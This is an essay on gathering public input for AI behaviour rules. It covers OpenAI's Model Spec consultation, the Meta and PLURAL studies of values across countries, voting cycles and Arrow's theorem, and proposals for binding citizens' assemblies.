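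Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, without having read the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate the public's agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the AI model on data about human preferences.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It refused to allow political messages tailored to individuals, despite substantial support among participants, and postponed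 a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

The consultation therefore changed the Model Spec, but it is harder to tell whether it changed ChatGPT, since OpenAI's models don't fully follow the Spec.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of the participants' preferences in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which lists about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Many of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They used the criteria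 to score existing models but did not train a new one on them.

### Preferences from several countries

Researchers at Meta carried out a much larger survey, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose among answers that reflected different values. For example, the answers to someone struggling with a loss might include comfort that draws on their faith and secular advice about giving it time.

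People differed widely, even within each of the five countries, whereas the 21 models tested almost always gave answers in English that were secular and favoured personal autonomy over security. Those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

This sameness also affects training. If a model offers four secular answers, a person who wants a religious one can't express that preference, however carefully the developer chose the sample of people. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and published them for any developer to use. Their training experiments used test versions of Meta's Llama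 models.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reused an international survey of values to avoid the cost of asking new people. The researchers had AI models turn the survey answers of 100 respondents from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. Each example has a prompt, an answer the respondent would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. The researchers then trained separate versions of a small model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Training brought the models closer to independent measures of those countries' cultures, reducing the error by up to 27.7%. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people in total also compared the trained models' answers with those of other models and found the trained models' answers more typical of their country.

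People's typical survey answers aren't necessarily the answers they want from a chatbot. The original survey asked about subjects such as family, work and the qualities people value in children, but not about how a chatbot should behave. A father who values obedience in his children may still want a chatbot to give his daughter both sides of an argument.

### When majority voting goes in a circle

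Better samples don't remove the problem of combining preferences that conflict. Suppose a chatbot can offer a grieving user religious comfort, offer secular comfort, or first ask what the user believes. Three groups of equal size rank the answers like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | Religious comfort | Secular comfort | Ask first |
| Atheists | Secular comfort | Ask first | Religious comfort |
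| Agnostics | Ask first | Religious comfort | Secular comfort |

Believers and agnostics prefer religious comfort to secular comfort, believers and atheists prefer secular comfort to asking first, and atheists and agnostics prefer asking first to religious comfort. Whichever answer the developer picks, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative.

If the developer holds the votes in stages, it can choose the winner by choosing the order. If the first vote is between religious comfort and secular comfort, religious comfort wins but then loses to asking first. If the first vote is between secular comfort and asking first, secular comfort wins but then loses to religious comfort.

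Training on people's comparisons has the same problem. A reward model, which predicts raters' choices, gives each answer a single score. To reproduce these majorities, religious comfort would have to score ln 2 (about 0.69) above secular comfort, secular comfort the same amount above asking first, and asking first the same amount above religious comfort, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the training leaves the model's default behaviour unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that this default would usually be secular.

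Group-aware consensus doesn't help here either, because if everyone approves of their first two choices, each answer has one group entirely against it and scores zero. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent overall ranking can satisfy a few modest conditions, including that no single person dictates the result.

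Exact cycles like this are probably uncommon. Most statements in the 2023 experiment had a clear majority for or against them. But agreeing that an AI should be objective is much easier than agreeing on what an objective answer about Crimea would be.

### One rule, national defaults or user choice

A developer can respond to such disagreements by setting one rule for everyone. This makes the most sense when the harm falls on people other than the user. For example, a user in Brazil shouldn't be able to choose a model that breaks into hospitals in Japan. In the case of the grieving user, a single rule gives only a third of people their first choice.

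Another response is to set different defaults by country. Suppose 60% of people in one country want religious comfort and 40% want secular comfort, while the shares are reversed in another country of the same size. One global default would suit half of all users, while national defaults would suit 60%. Zhang and colleagues' survey found wide differences within each country, which suggests that such small gains may be common. National defaults are more useful where the right answer depends on the country, as in questions about tenancy law.

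Letting users choose could satisfy nearly everyone in the grief example. OpenAI already works roughly this way, letting users change defaults but not hard rules. However, many users never change a default, so whoever sets it still has a lot of influence. User choice also works badly when the answer is meant for someone else, as with tailored political messages, which users would mostly send to other voters.

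For most questions, letting users choose within a few global rules seems better than setting defaults by country. OpenAI has suggested it might one day offer several defaults based on different value systems. Users could pick one themselves, so the company wouldn't have to guess which suits them from their location.

### Criticisms and replies

The samples are easy to criticise. Outside the United States, OpenAI's consultation averaged about 37 people per country, and a random poll of that size has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Participants also had to read English, which excludes most people in many countries. Agarwal and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset for drawing more than 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain, although it covered 75 countries. Their own sample of 100 people per country matches national populations by sex, age and education, but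 it would include only about two people from a minority that makes up 2% of a country.

Defenders of public input can reply that even a flawed sample is broader than the staff of one company in San Francisco. More funding can fix many of the sampling flaws, as Meta's survey of 15,000 people shows. But it doesn't settle which questions to ask, and so far the researchers or the company have chosen most of the prompts.

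A more serious criticism is that companies can ignore the results. OpenAI set them aside when it refused to allow tailored political messages. It had a good reason, because participants had judged each prompt separately without considering the effect of a campaign sending a million such messages. A survey shouldn't settle that question alone. But OpenAI also decided for itself whether its reason was good enough, and it could reject another change in the same way just because it would cost the company money.

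National defaults could also serve censorship. A government could tell developers that its citizens value harmony and want models to avoid criticising officials. The techniques that fit a model to Indian or Brazilian values would work for this too (the "censor's toolkit" argument). Surveys are a weak defence where people are afraid to answer honestly. The best reply is that a default does much less harm than a ban if users can see it and switch it off. If the government forbids switching it off, it is censorship, whatever a survey found. A majority can also want to silence a minority without any government pressure, so some protections shouldn't depend on a vote.

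### What would make public input binding

Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, discusses a proposal called Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies help to draft the principles that AI systems must follow. He sees regulation as the way to turn public values into duties that someone can enforce. In practice, this would probably need four things:

1. A body independent of the developer chooses the questions and selects the participants by lot.
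2. The developer has to adopt the result by a fixed date or publish its reasons for refusing, which a regulator can reject.
3. Independent evaluators test whether the released model follows the result.
4. The regulator can fine a developer that fails, or public bodies can stop buying its models.

Citizens' assemblies on other subjects show how much the second requirement matters. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum the following year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Most participants in AI consultations get less of a commitment than Macron gave.

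The third requirement is the hardest to meet with current methods. When Hitzig and colleagues tested their criteria on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A regulator could hardly fine a company on that basis, but it could more easily enforce a simple requirement, such as that companies tell users about a national default and let them change it.

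American courts might block the government from imposing an assembly's principles on a developer's speech. A company could instead promise in advance to adopt any principle that passes a published threshold, unless an outside panel finds it dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission could then treat a broken promise as deceptive. The UN's Global Dialogue could host a worldwide assembly but couldn't make a developer follow its principles, so other countries would have to use access to their markets as leverage.

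Any government with the power to enforce public values will be tempted to decide what they are. China already requires developers to follow "core socialist values", and its government did not ask a random sample of citizens what those values should be. A law that makes an assembly's decisions binding should therefore bar ministers from choosing the assembly's members or questions, and require the assembly to publish its votes.
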